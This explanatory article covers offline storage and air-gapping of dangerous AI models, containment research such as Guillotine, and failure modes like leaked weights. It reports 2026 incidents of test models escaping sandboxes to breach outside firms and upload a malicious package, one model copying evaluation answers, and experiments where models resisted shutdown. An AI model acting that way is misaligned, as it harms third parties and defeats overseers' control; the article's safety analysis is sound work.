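# Taking a dangerous AI's storage offline, and deciding whether to switch it on again

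## What does it mean to take an AI's storage offline?

Taking an AI's storage offline means stopping an AI model and then disconnecting the drives that hold it, so that nobody can reach the files over a network. Developers usually consider this for a model they judge too dangerous to run, at least for now, but that somebody may want to study or use later. It goes further than switching off a service, which leaves the drives connected, but it doesn't delete the files.

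No company is publicly known to have taken storage offline because it held a dangerous frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The steps involved are ordinary computing, though. Companies publish instructions for loading and running large models, organisations have long kept disconnected backups, and a few computer scientists have written about how to hold a dangerous AI in a sealed test environment. Any account of the procedure has to build on those materials rather than on a real case.

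### What is running, and what a power cut removes

A large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model gives useful output. To run the model again, someone must have stored these numbers and the code that runs them.

On disk, a model's weights are files of numbers. MLX Community's *Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407-4bit*, a third party's compressed copy of an older model from the French company Mistral AI, is a folder of fourteen numbered files of about 5 gigabytes each, plus a 717-byte configuration file. The files do nothing by themselves. To get answers from them, an operator starts a serving program, which copies the numbers into the memory of accelerators, the chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic.

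The software company Red Hat publishes a guide to doing this with Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters. The operator points the program to the settings, states the format of the weight files and spreads the model over eight accelerators. The operator also has to specify Mistral's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the units the model processes, because the program does not detect it. A folder containing only the weights is therefore not quite a working model, though the missing parts are small and usually easy to find elsewhere. While the model runs, the program keeps a cache of intermediate results from the current conversation.

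Many models now run as agents, meaning that a program calls the model repeatedly and lets it use tools, such as a command line or a browser. An agent also has two things that are not part of the model: saved notes that let a later run continue the work, and credentials (passwords and access keys) that let it into other systems.

Cutting the power erases the working copy of the weights and the cache, because accelerator memory keeps data only while it has current. An operator could rebuild nearly all of this lost data within minutes. The files on disk and the saved notes survive unchanged. Credentials remain valid because the services that check them still have power. Programs that an agent started on other machines also keep running.

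In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) give a different reason not to take comfort in that switch. They argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across the board, could find ways around a shutdown if it understood its situation, for instance by copying itself to other computers. Their argument rests on what such a system would have reason to do, not on an experiment. The point about disks and credentials holds for any model because it assumes nothing about motives.

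### Air gaps, strict and loose

An air gap means that a computer or storage device has no wired or wireless network connection to the outside. Synac's glossary entry *air gap* adds that any data crossing the gap must be moved by hand, under human control, as when a person carries a disk across a room. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes doing the same with a USB drive.

The backup industry now uses "air gap" more loosely. IBM's *What is an air gap?* (Flinders and Smalley, 2024) lists physical, logical and cloud air gaps. For a physical air gap, staff remove the storage from its system and cut its network connections. A logical air gap is a software partition between machines that remain connected, and a cloud air gap is a copy at a backup provider's site. Flinders and Smalley rate both as less secure than a physical air gap. Neither should count as offline for a dangerous model,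 because someone with the right password could reconnect the data remotely.

Air-gapped backups also serve a different purpose. A company keeps one because it fears losing its data and wants it back quickly after an attack. Flinders and Smalley describe a one-way flow, in which data enters the isolated system and nobody copies it out again. That practice suits a locked-away model well. But backup practice also favors duplicate copies and fast recovery, which are undesirable when the worry is that the model will come back.

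### Four states of a withdrawn model

After a developer withdraws a model from service, the model can be in any of four states. People use "offline" for at least three of them, which causes a lot of confusion.

The weakest form is stopped but still connected, meaning operators have ended the running processes but the weights remain on networked disks. Anyone with authorized or stolen access can copy the files or start the model again. Starting it takes about as long as loading the files into the accelerators, typically minutes. The model may also restart without human action, because the software that manages large services restarts processes that have died unless someone has changed its settings.

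Isolated running means operating the model on computers behind an air gap, which researchers might do to study it. The model is still computing, so it can produce text that misleads or persuades the staff, and it can attack the machines it runs on. Babcock and colleagues say an air gap alone is not enough, because it reduces the channels in and out but does nothing to protect the test data or the hardware from tampering. They also doubt that the gap would last, because developers create unintended connections when they work around technical problems. Updates have to come in on portable drives, which is how the Stuxnet virus got into air-gapped computers in Iran's nuclear programme, as Flinders and Smalley recount. Reconnecting the model takes as long as plugging in a cable.

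In offline storage, the weights are on disconnected media and the model is not running anywhere. However capable the model was when it ran, it computes nothing while stored, so it cannot plan an escape or persuade anyone to do anything. The remaining danger comes from other copies, which may be connected or even running, and from people who hold the drive, might steal it, or might decide to plug it in.

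Whoever has the drive could also restart the model fairly quickly. A restart means running a stopped model again, whether for study, limited use or full service, and the hardware it needs is modest by industry standards. According to *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a page from the project behind the widely used serving program vLLM, that model runs on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, or on four of the newer B200s in a compressed version. Mistral describes this as a single node, meaning one server. By comparison, Mistral trained the successor, Large 4, on 3,800 GPUs, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). Whoever has the drive doesn't need to repeat the training, which is the expensive part. With a suitable server at hand, a restart from offline storage would probably take hours, so a delay of weeks would have to come from locks, distance and rules.

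Destruction means making every known copy of the weights unrecoverable by overwriting them, shredding the drives or discarding the decryption keys. Nobody can then do anything with the model unless a copy turns up that nobody knew about, though someone could train another like it at roughly the original cost.

### Taking one model offline

There is no known precedent, so the order of work below is based on ordinary data-centre practice. It is approximate, and the early steps would overlap.

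1. Stop every running instance. A popular model runs as many identical copies at once, and internal tools, test versions and training runs that started from the same weights all count. The operator also has to disable the software that restarts dead processes.
2. Revoke credentials. This covers the keys that agents held and also the ones that let staff and programs read the weight files. It should happen at the same moment as the first step if at all possible: when operators stop a hundred agents one by one, the agents still running have working keys in the meantime.
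3. List the copies. Training leaves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at intervals. Engineers make compressed versions and versions with extra training. Serving machines often keep a local copy so that they start faster, and there may be more copies in backups, at cloud partners or with outside testers. A search for exact duplicates will miss many of these, because a compressed version is a different file with a different checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents). Copies that nobody knows of are a separate and harder problem.
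4. Disconnect or remove the media. The copy worth keeping goes onto a drive that leaves the machine, preferably after encryption; Flinders and Smalley point out that a thief who reaches an encrypted backup still cannot read it. Staff then disconnect or wipe the rest.
5. Verify. Before anyone wipes anything, the checksum of the stored copy should match that of the original. Afterwards someone should try to start the model from each of its old locations and see the attempt fail.
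6. Record custody. A custodian is a person or body that holds the stored weights or part of the means to unlock them. The record gives the drive's serial number and checksum, its place and its custodian, and every occasion on which someone opens the container. If several custodians hold parts of a split key, it also lists who has which part.

Verification also covers the computers that ran the model. Babcock and colleagues want any container for a dangerous AI to support "secure reset", which means staff can return the hardware to a pristine state after a test. This works only if the AI never had access that would let it rewrite firmware, the low-level software built into a device. They also note that deleted files can remain readable in a disk's free space. If a model had deep access to a machine, wiping the disks may not be enough, and it is more cautious to replace parts.

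If a real attempt went wrong, it would probably be because the list of copies was incomplete. Anyone can see that a process has stopped, but no one can tell just by looking at the list whether a copy is missing.

### When there is no drive to pull

If a developer keeps its weights on a few machines of its own, a technician can take the storage offline by removing the drives. But much of the industry keeps its files in cloud storage, on a provider's machines, where this doesn't work.

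A cloud storage service typically cuts a large file into pieces and keeps each piece, or enough spare data to rebuild it, on several machines, often in more than one building. The customer sees only a file name. The drives that hold the file change as old ones wear out, and they also hold pieces of other customers' files. If a technician found one of these drives and pulled it, the service would treat it as broken and rebuild the missing pieces elsewhere from the remaining data, because providers design these systems to keep files intact when a drive is lost.

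Taking a cloud-stored model offline therefore means copying it and then deleting the originals. The developer downloads the weights to a drive it owns, which temporarily adds a copy, checks them, and orders the provider to delete the originals along with old versions and backups. Providers commonly keep deleted data for a set period in case of accidents, so the deletion may not be final for days or weeks, and the developer mostly has to take the provider's word that the data is gone. Flinders and Smalley note that cloud backup customers have to work within the provider's service rules. Until the last replica is gone, the provider is in effect a custodian of the model, even if nobody planned that.

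### How big a model is, and how fast it moves

Mistral Large 4, which the company announced in October 2026, gives a sense of scale. Exame reports from the technical documentation that it has 1.05 trillion parameters. A common format uses two bytes, or 16 binary digits, for each one:

1.05 trillion parameters × 2 bytes = 2.1 trillion bytes, or 2.1 terabytes.

One large hard drive holds that much data with plenty of room to spare. The data is 16.8 trillion bits, so a link that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second moves it in 1,680 seconds, or 28 minutes.

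That assumes the link runs at full speed throughout. Spheron, a cloud GPU vendor, tells customers to expect one to two hours for the 675-gigabyte version of Large 3, which is 0.75 to 1.5 gigabits per second. At that rate, Large 4 would take roughly three to six hours.

Large 4 is a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on any given piece of text, but all of it has to be stored because different text calls on different parts. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains that each step uses four of the model's 128 specialised sub-networks, or experts, along with one shared one. Together these have about 50 billion parameters (Exame has 49 billion, news.at 52). systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI*, a wiki page, says of Mistral's earlier models that the design saves arithmetic but does not cut storage down to the active part.

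Compression shrinks the files. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, puts the version with four bits per parameter at about 610 gigabytes, which would cross the same 10-gigabit link in around eight minutes. An outside group, Unsloth, has compressed the model to 233 gigabytes, which would take about three minutes. Lautier adds that nobody has published a measurement of how much this lowers the model's quality, so the smallest file may be a noticeably worse model.

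By these numbers, the whole model fits in a small safe, which helps people who want to lock it away but also helps a thief. If the staff who can disconnect the storage need half an hour to get on a call, a thief copying at full speed will already have finished.

Large 4 is useful only as an example of size, because no one can take it offline any more. Mistral lists it as open-weight, and according to news.at the files have been on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, since 29 October 2026. Arab 48's *نموذج ذكاء اصطناعي أوروبي بتريليون معامل يدخل مرحلة الإتاحة المفتوحة* (2026) reports that Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president for science, conceded to Reuters that publishing the weights makes it very hard to restrict access to a model. Even if Mistral switched off its own servers, everyone who had downloaded the files could keep running them.

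## Why do researchers want dangerous models physically cut off?

A developer that still holds every copy of a model can cut it off. For more than a decade, some computer scientists have argued that developers should do so, at least until they know what the model will do. They mostly mean running the model in isolation, rather than locking its drive in a safe. The early papers propose designs for this, but their authors had no dangerous AI to test them on. Since July 2026, advocates have also been able to cite real incidents in which models under test broke into other organisations' systems.

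### The confinement problem

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) tried to formalise what he called the AI confinement problem, which is roughly how to hold an AI in an environment where information gets out only if the people in charge have approved it. The philosopher David Chalmers had already raised the question under the name "leakproofing". Yampolskiy thought a better protocol might delay the harm from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, while letting people benefit from it, but he didn't promise a permanent solution.

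Much of his work was about restricting what the AI could tell anyone. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, write that he ranked forms of communication by how much information they carry and looked for questions that would be safe to ask the AI.

In a 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues asked readers to imagine an AGI trained to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game. A capable enough system might use such bugs too, then look for more in the underlying software, because each step out of the game would allow a higher score. It could end up running on an ordinary server, possibly with a route to the internet, even though nobody gave it a bad goal. A developer has to run a test to find out whether a system behaves like this, and that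 test may itself be dangerous.

They therefore wanted a container around any such test, and they listed what it would have to do besides the secure reset of the hardware:

- block every channel that the developers did not intend, including radio interference from the machine itself;
- keep logs and debugging tools out of the AI's control, so that engineers see what the system really computed;
- support tripwires, which are automatic checks that halt the run if the AI goes somewhere it shouldn't, and which the AI can neither remove nor study in detail;
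- make runs repeatable, so that engineers can reproduce strange behavior and look into it;
- keep simultaneous tests from passing information to one another.

An air gap covers only part of the first item. It also leaves open the channel staff use deliberately when they read what the AI writes. Babcock and colleagues cite role-plays in which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI and persuaded people playing its gatekeepers to let him out, even though the gatekeepers had money at stake. These games were between people, so they are weak evidence of how persuasive any actual model is, but they do suggest that a person who talks with a contained AI is a weak point in its containment.

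For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws for common sandboxes, which are software barriers that limit what other programs can reach. Every major product they checked had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. They concluded that no such product would hold against something smarter than a person. They still regarded containment as a way to test and develop systems that would eventually not need it, but they did not think it could hold a superintelligence permanently.

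### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) gives the most detailed design with a physical cut-off. It describes a hypervisor for dangerous AIs. A hypervisor is software that runs other systems in separate compartments and decides which hardware they may use. In this design, the model runs on its own processor cores, and no wires connect these to the hypervisor's memory. Each time the model needs a disk, a network or a GPU, it has to send a request to the hypervisor, which can log or refuse it. The hypervisor can also freeze the model and read its memory. The design would need purpose-built chips, and the paper reports no working system.

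Mickens and colleagues want a switch that physically disconnects cables as a fallback in case a model defeats the software, network and chip barriers together. They assume the model studies its own container for flaws. They borrow the idea of a fallback from nuclear plants and aircraft, where engineers avoid relying on a single safeguard. A model that had taken over the supervising software could block a shutdown command sent through it, but would need a person's help to plug a network cable back in.

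The design has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model runs and uses its supervised connections | Nothing to undo |
| Probation | Administrators restrict inputs or outputs, or log more | Lift the restrictions |
| Severed | The model loses every connection, but its cores stay on so that staff can examine it | Restore the connections |
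| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | Reconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | As offline, but the switches damage the cables | Replace the cables by hand |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the cores, cables, cooling and other equipment | No way back for that installation |

Temporary shutdown therefore covers both "offline" and "decapitation", though restarting after decapitation takes longer because somebody has to fetch and fit new cables. Only immolation is permanent, and only for one site. If the developer keeps a backup in another building, the weights survive the fire and the model isn't destroyed.

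Guillotine's "offline" level also differs a little from offline storage. The machine is powered off and disconnected from any network, but its drives can stay in place. Anyone with access to the room and the right cables could restart the model, unless a rule or a lock prevented it.

Under the rule Mickens and colleagues propose, seven administrators control the level of isolation. Any three can tighten it, but loosening it takes five. A model trying to escape would therefore have to persuade five administrators. It would also have to persuade five to prevent a shutdown, since any three who held out could order one. The supervising software may tighten isolation on its own but never loosen it, and the system goes offline automatically if the administrators' console and the supervising cores lose contact.

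Although Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which Mickens directs, describes Guillotine as air-gapped, the paper allows a model at the standard level to communicate with the outside world under supervision. The model is physically cut off only when something has gone wrong, so the design still depends on a person or system noticing in time. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector of bad behavior as a black box and largely leave its design to others.

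They also concede that AGI did not exist when they wrote and that their discussion was therefore speculative.

### What happened in 2026

The incidents that changed the debate involved models that companies were already testing, including one that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and some of Hugging Face's systems. The models were running with reduced safeguards. The one chiefly responsible was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that Sol also took part.

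dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* puts the swarm of agents that broke out and attacked Hugging Face at more than 1,200. Hugging Face was not the only outsider affected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds a customer of the company Modal Labs and a user's account at a service that Axios does not name.

The barrier in OpenAI's tests consisted of controls on a network that still had a route to the internet. The tests weren't isolated within the company either. The agents could reach infrastructure that the tests shared with other work, and they could communicate through unauthorized channels. The 2016 list of requirements included keeping tests from passing information to one another. An air gap around the whole test network would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have stopped the agents from coordinating or taking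 over other machines on the same side of the gap.

Axios reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff on call traced it to the agents and decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation. This may be the most useful detail of the incident for advocates of a physical cut, because an air gap that is already in place doesn't depend on anyone making the right decision at short notice. The alert has also had little outside scrutiny. Two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike separately helped to check what the models had done on OpenAI's and other companies' networks, according to OpenAI (2026).

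Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its Claude models had breached real companies, InfoCom reports. A testing partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. Two of the companies learned of the breach from Anthropic. Meta confirmed in August that its model Muse Spark had breached another company after a similar error.

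Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, also got around the limits of its test environment and copied answers to the evaluation from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. dpa-AFX names Google among the companies that reported autonomous hacking, but doesn't say what Google's model reached or which form of isolation was missing.

OpenAI had a barrier that failed, while Anthropic and Meta had open connections where staff believed there were none. Physical disconnection would help with both problems, but most with the second, because a technician can check whether a cable is plugged in much more easily than whether a set of network rules is correct. It isn't foolproof, because people under pressure do plug cables back in. In every case with published details, the test machines still had some route to the outside, so the incidents are good evidence against relying on connected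 sandboxes but not a direct test of how well an air gap would have held against the same models.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic about catastrophic AI risk, sees the incidents as engineering failures and not as signs of an existential danger, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists*. He seems to be right about the engineering failures, at least in the case of the open connections. But someone who accepts his diagnosis can still want the air gap, because engineers will go on making mistakes, and a mistake does more harm to other people when the system under test is good at breaking into computers.

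### What the scientists asked for

On 13 October 2026, scientists published an open letter on ai-security-letter.org. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed it, told Riehl that the drafters had first talked to people in both AI and security (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

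They made three requests, which dpa-AFX quotes in full:

1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models should adopt high-assurance containment immediately, and should "initially default to air gapping".
2. Governments and experts should help to set up an international body. It would standardise methods of alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and of containment that allow more access than an air gap does, and it would keep a record of containment failures.
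3. Companies must report security incidents that involve such failures to this body, which would eventually make them public.

The number of signatures depends on the date. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported more than 200 on the day of release, although Riehl reported more than 400 the same day. Punto Informatico's *Oltre 400 scienziati chiedono la supervisione dell'AI* then gave 415, dpa-AFX gave 463 from 34 countries, and InfoCom counted 499 on 19 October.

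The signatories' first request is that cyber-capable models run behind an air gap by default, where researchers can study them. They do not ask anyone to stop running these models and store the weights offline, and none of the three requests covers what to do with a model that proves too dangerous even for a sealed laboratory.

The scope of the request is less clear. NDTV presents it as a rule for testing, which companies could follow without changing their products. The wording that dpa-AFX quotes also covers organisations "deploying" such models. A company can't sell an air-gapped model over the internet, so on a literal reading the default would take cyber-capable models out of most commercial services until the new standards exist. InfoCom describes these models as able to find and exploit software flaws, which most leading models can now do to some degree. The signatories may well have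 meant something narrower. InfoCom does report that they expect some models to remain connected, and that they want developers to set permissions for these models that account for how poorly anyone can predict what a model will do.

The letter has no legal force. It came about a month after six technology companies accepted voluntary safety measures in a White House accord. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, from the technology site Lowyat.NET, reports that the letter's signatories consider voluntary commitments insufficient. They also blame the companies for some of what happened, calling it "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, thinks the EU's AI Act already deals with the risk, according to The News International.

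### What isolation costs

An isolated model is much less useful, as the people who proposed isolation knew from the start. Babcock and colleagues sorted containment into light, medium and heavy according to how much it hampers the developer. At the heavy end, an AI that may answer only a few multiple-choice questions has little chance of persuading anyone to release it, but hardly anyone would bother to build it. They counted air-gapping among the measures with significant drawbacks. In 2017 they added that a container that is awkward to use can be worse than a useless one, because a frustrated researcher will eventually break something important to get around it.

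Isolation also makes testing less reliable. An agent that will browse, download software and deal with strangers' websites in normal use behaves differently without them. Staff can build replicas inside the air gap, but a replica is smaller and tidier than the internet, and a capable model may recognize it. Babcock and colleagues expected that an AGI that knew it was being tested would try to pass, so good behavior in an obvious replica wouldn't prove much.

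How serious this is depends on the test. According to InfoCom, the OpenAI models were working on ExploitGym, in which agents try to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks. The set is fixed, so staff could presumably load the affected programs first and then disconnect the machines. For a test of how an agent handles the live web, there is no such easy substitute for a connection.

Simon Blanchette, a lecturer in management, argues in McGill University's *OpenAI safety test exposes gaps in AI governance* (2026) that a safety test can shift risk onto third parties who never agreed to take part. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how realistic OpenAI's evaluation should be. Blanchette also warns that a "kill switch" of the kind proposed in the United States helps only after developers notice that a model has escaped.

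The signatories address the loss of usefulness in their second request, which is for the international body to standardise methods that, "unlike air gapping, allow for greater access outside the sandbox", including internet connections. A developer would start with an air gap and could open connections as better containment became available. This is a reasonable answer if the standards come soon. But the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* forecasts that making computer security strong enough for robust containment will probably take years, while AI capabilities advance much faster. A company that accepted the default in October 2026 could therefore end up running its cyber-capable models behind an air gap for several generations, while competitors that had not accepted it sold theirs online.

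## When does disconnecting the storage fail to contain the system?

Taking storage offline contains a model only if the disconnected drives hold every copy and nothing the model did earlier keeps causing harm. No such case is publicly known, so the evidence comes from how companies build and train current systems, tests of published models, and analysts' scenarios.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Can't we just unplug it?* lists six properties that make any system hard to switch off: it acts too fast for people to respond, people don't notice the danger, it runs in many places at once, people depend on it, it can defend itself, or it can copy itself and grow. One of these properties can be enough if it is strong, and most of them cause trouble even when a technician can physically remove the drive.

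### Copies outside the safe

Engineers consider it a serious flaw if one broken part can bring down a whole system, so they spread services over many machines and plan for someone cutting the power to some of them. *Can't we just unplug it?* points out that this makes a system harder to withdraw, because someone has to find and deal with every copy.

An unlisted copy on the developer's own machines is the mildest case, because it does nothing until somebody starts it and the developer still controls the computers around it. But while that copy exists, the model is at best stopped but still connected, however securely the official copy is stored. A developer that has disconnected every copy it knows about should therefore keep the old access keys revoked, keep searching for other copies, and monitor its accelerators for unexplained jobs.

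The situation is much worse if the weights have been exfiltrated, meaning that a thief, an insider or an AI has copied them out of their owner's control. Disconnecting the owner's drives has no effect on the stolen copy. A thief may at least want to keep it secret, in which case few people have it and investigators may be able to find them.

If the developer published the weights, anyone could have a copy, so there is no particular person to look for. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous skills, and its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a model's weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can often train away a model's refusals too, though the two open models AISI tested put up little resistance even without this training. One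 of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got around this by asking again.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, are somewhat less pessimistic about published weights. Running a large model at scale takes specialised chips, which usually sit in big data centres and cost more than most people can pay, so governments can still intervene there. This argument applies well to someone who wants to run a hundred thousand agents, but less well to a criminal who wants one capable hacking assistant, because a single server with eight GPUs can run a model as large as Mistral Large 3.

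### Machines with many owners

A developer may also train or run a model in several places at once. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company coordinates the work across several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. In decentralised training, many participants contribute computers and no central body is in charge.

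Both arrangements rely on data parallelism. Each group of machines trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the copies periodically combine what they have learned. Disconnecting the storage at one site therefore leaves working copies at the others. A single company that runs all the sites can still order them all to stop, but staff in several buildings have to act at about the same time.

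With decentralised training, there may be nobody to give that order. Newer training methods cut communication between copies, often by a factor of as much as 500, so participants can use ordinary internet connections. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1, a model from the start-up Prime Intellect, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. In a peer-to-peer version, computers assign one another work without a central server. When one drops out, the rest reorganise and carry on, and a replacement gets what it needs from its neighbours. If the police seized one participant's drives, the network would recover as it does from a routine breakdown.

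When Kryś and colleagues wrote in mid-2025, no training network was fully decentralised. Start-ups had trained models from scratch over the internet, but these had only around 10 billion parameters, compared with 675 billion for Mistral Large 3, and did worse on tests than other models of their size. Kryś and colleagues expect companies with huge data centres to stay ahead, so for the next few years a dangerous new model will probably come from a developer that can be located. The more immediate worry is that people could take weights that a company trained centrally and published, and run them on a peer-to-peer network. Kryś and colleagues note that developers are already working on this.

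### What carries on after the model stops

After a model's drives go into storage, the programs it installed, the accounts it opened and the files it changed are still there. For instance, pulling Anthropic's drives would not have removed the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded in 2026 from any of the systems it reached. Something that can copy itself, as a computer virus does, might keep spreading. *Can't we just unplug it?* observes that people rarely manage to switch off things that replicate, and usually have to protect whatever the thing uses to grow or wait until that runs out.

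After a shutdown, somebody has to go through what the model did and undo it, using the model's logs. These are easy to lose if staff wipe every machine the model touched. Copying the logs to separate storage before wiping adds a step when everyone is in a hurry, but without them staff won't know where to look for the changes the model made.

Dependence on a model can also prevent a shutdown. If hospitals and banks have built their work around the model, a technician can still remove its drives as easily as before, but far more people have a reason to stop that from happening. *Can't we just unplug it?* compares this with companies that governments call too big to fail, and asks who the "we" in its title would be. The essay expects this kind of pressure to arrive before the others, and expects emotional attachment to AI companions, and misplaced concern for their welfare, to count perhaps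 as much as money. Institutions have to address this before an emergency, either by not relying on unproven systems or by preparing to do without them. For example, a hospital that has kept its old procedures in working order can accept a shutdown it would otherwise fight.

A stop can also come too late, because a system may gain power faster than people can react or so slowly that nobody notices. OpenAI's staff received an alert in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, but let the test continue. A faster switch would not have helped, and the essay rates faster shutdown mechanisms as only a minor help. Delay is harmful mostly because it gives the other conditions time to arise, as when someone copies the weights or the model starts something that continues without it. Even a late disconnection is worthwhile, since it prevents further copying from those drives.

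### Leaks across an air gap

Security researchers have shown that air gaps can leak. This matters when a model is run in isolation, because a capable model has time to look for a leak and can produce something to send through it. The risk grows with the model's ability and how long it runs.

A leak hardly matters while the storage is unpowered, because a drive on a shelf runs no program that could use the leak. So researchers who study a dangerous model in isolation can lower the risk a good deal by returning the model to offline storage between experiments.

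### Would the model let people stop it?

None of these conditions requires a model to want anything. There is a separate debate about whether capable AI agents would resist being switched off, and much of the argument that AI could destroy humanity depends on the answer. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the pessimists have made their case. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines the claim that it is difficult to design an agent with three features:

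- it shuts down on request when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction;
- it does not try to prevent people from making that request;
- it otherwise pursues its goals competently.

The best-known argument for the claim is that an agent can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running, so most agents will try to keep running. Thorstad answers that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that an existential catastrophe would ruin many of them. The argument needs further assumptions about which goals an agent has and how it weighs them, and he thinks its supporters still have to defend those assumptions.

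Thorstad makes similar objections to two mathematical results. One is Elliott Thornley's proof that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably try to stop its shutdown button from being pressed. Thorstad points out that nobody in this model has asked the agent to shut down. An urgent request from a person is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. He compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat something foul it has found but drops it when told to.

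The other result, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that training determines how an agent behaves only in situations like those it met in training, and that in other situations every set of preferences that fits the training is equally likely. Shutdown is then improbable in a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to carry on. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because current models apply what they have learned to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

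In one experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. With an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply. As Thorstad points out, the resistance appeared in one task where nothing harmful was at stake, and the stubborn behavior came mostly from one model.

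He is persuasive about the gaps in these arguments. But those gaps are not evidence that future agents will comply, and the experiments used models from 2025.

Even if he is right and every future agent stops when asked, these problems could still occur. A thief running stolen weights would not ask the model to stop, and could probably train it not to comply. On a peer-to-peer network, nobody can make the request on behalf of all the participants. A malicious package would stay where the model put it, and customers who depend on the service would still object just as strongly. Compliance would mainly make some of these situations less likely. A cooperative model would not copy itself to avoid a shutdown, and it could tell the staff which systems it had changed, so any forgotten copies would be ones that people had made.

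Models can also spread for reasons unrelated to shutdown. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were working on a cybersecurity test. Thorstad considers developers who want an agent to be both competent and safe, but someone else might build one to be hard to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building emergency brakes, but researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

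### If the AI has already spread worldwide

If several of these failures happened together and a hostile AI were running on computers all over the world, the developer's own drives would matter little. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American policy research organisation RAND, assesses what a government might try then. He defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control and in ways their developers or users did not intend, and he deals only with the most extreme cases. He considers three measures that could have worldwide reach and that the United States might take alone and at short notice.

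The most violent is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. A pulse at full strength can damage small components, but ordinary buildings weaken it. Metal siding without windows cuts the field about tenfold, and large computing facilities may be similarly well shielded. One detonation produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take:

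15 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² per detonation = 150 detonations.

The pulses would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. Vermeer says they would also have to hurt the AI more than the people fighting it, who need electricity and computers too. Other nuclear powers would have to believe that the pulses were not an attack on them. He thinks it extremely unlikely that all these conditions would be met. If the authorities know which data centres the AI is using, they would do better to cut the power there.

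Shutting down the internet could slow an AI that spreads and coordinates online. Vermeer looks at three ways to do it:

- Disrupt the system that chooses routes for data between networks. The United States would need control of nearly all the largest network providers, and most of them are probably based abroad.
- Shut down the root servers of the domain name system, the internet's address book. Twelve organisations run them and nine are American, which makes this more feasible. But stored copies of the address book would keep most sites reachable for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly.
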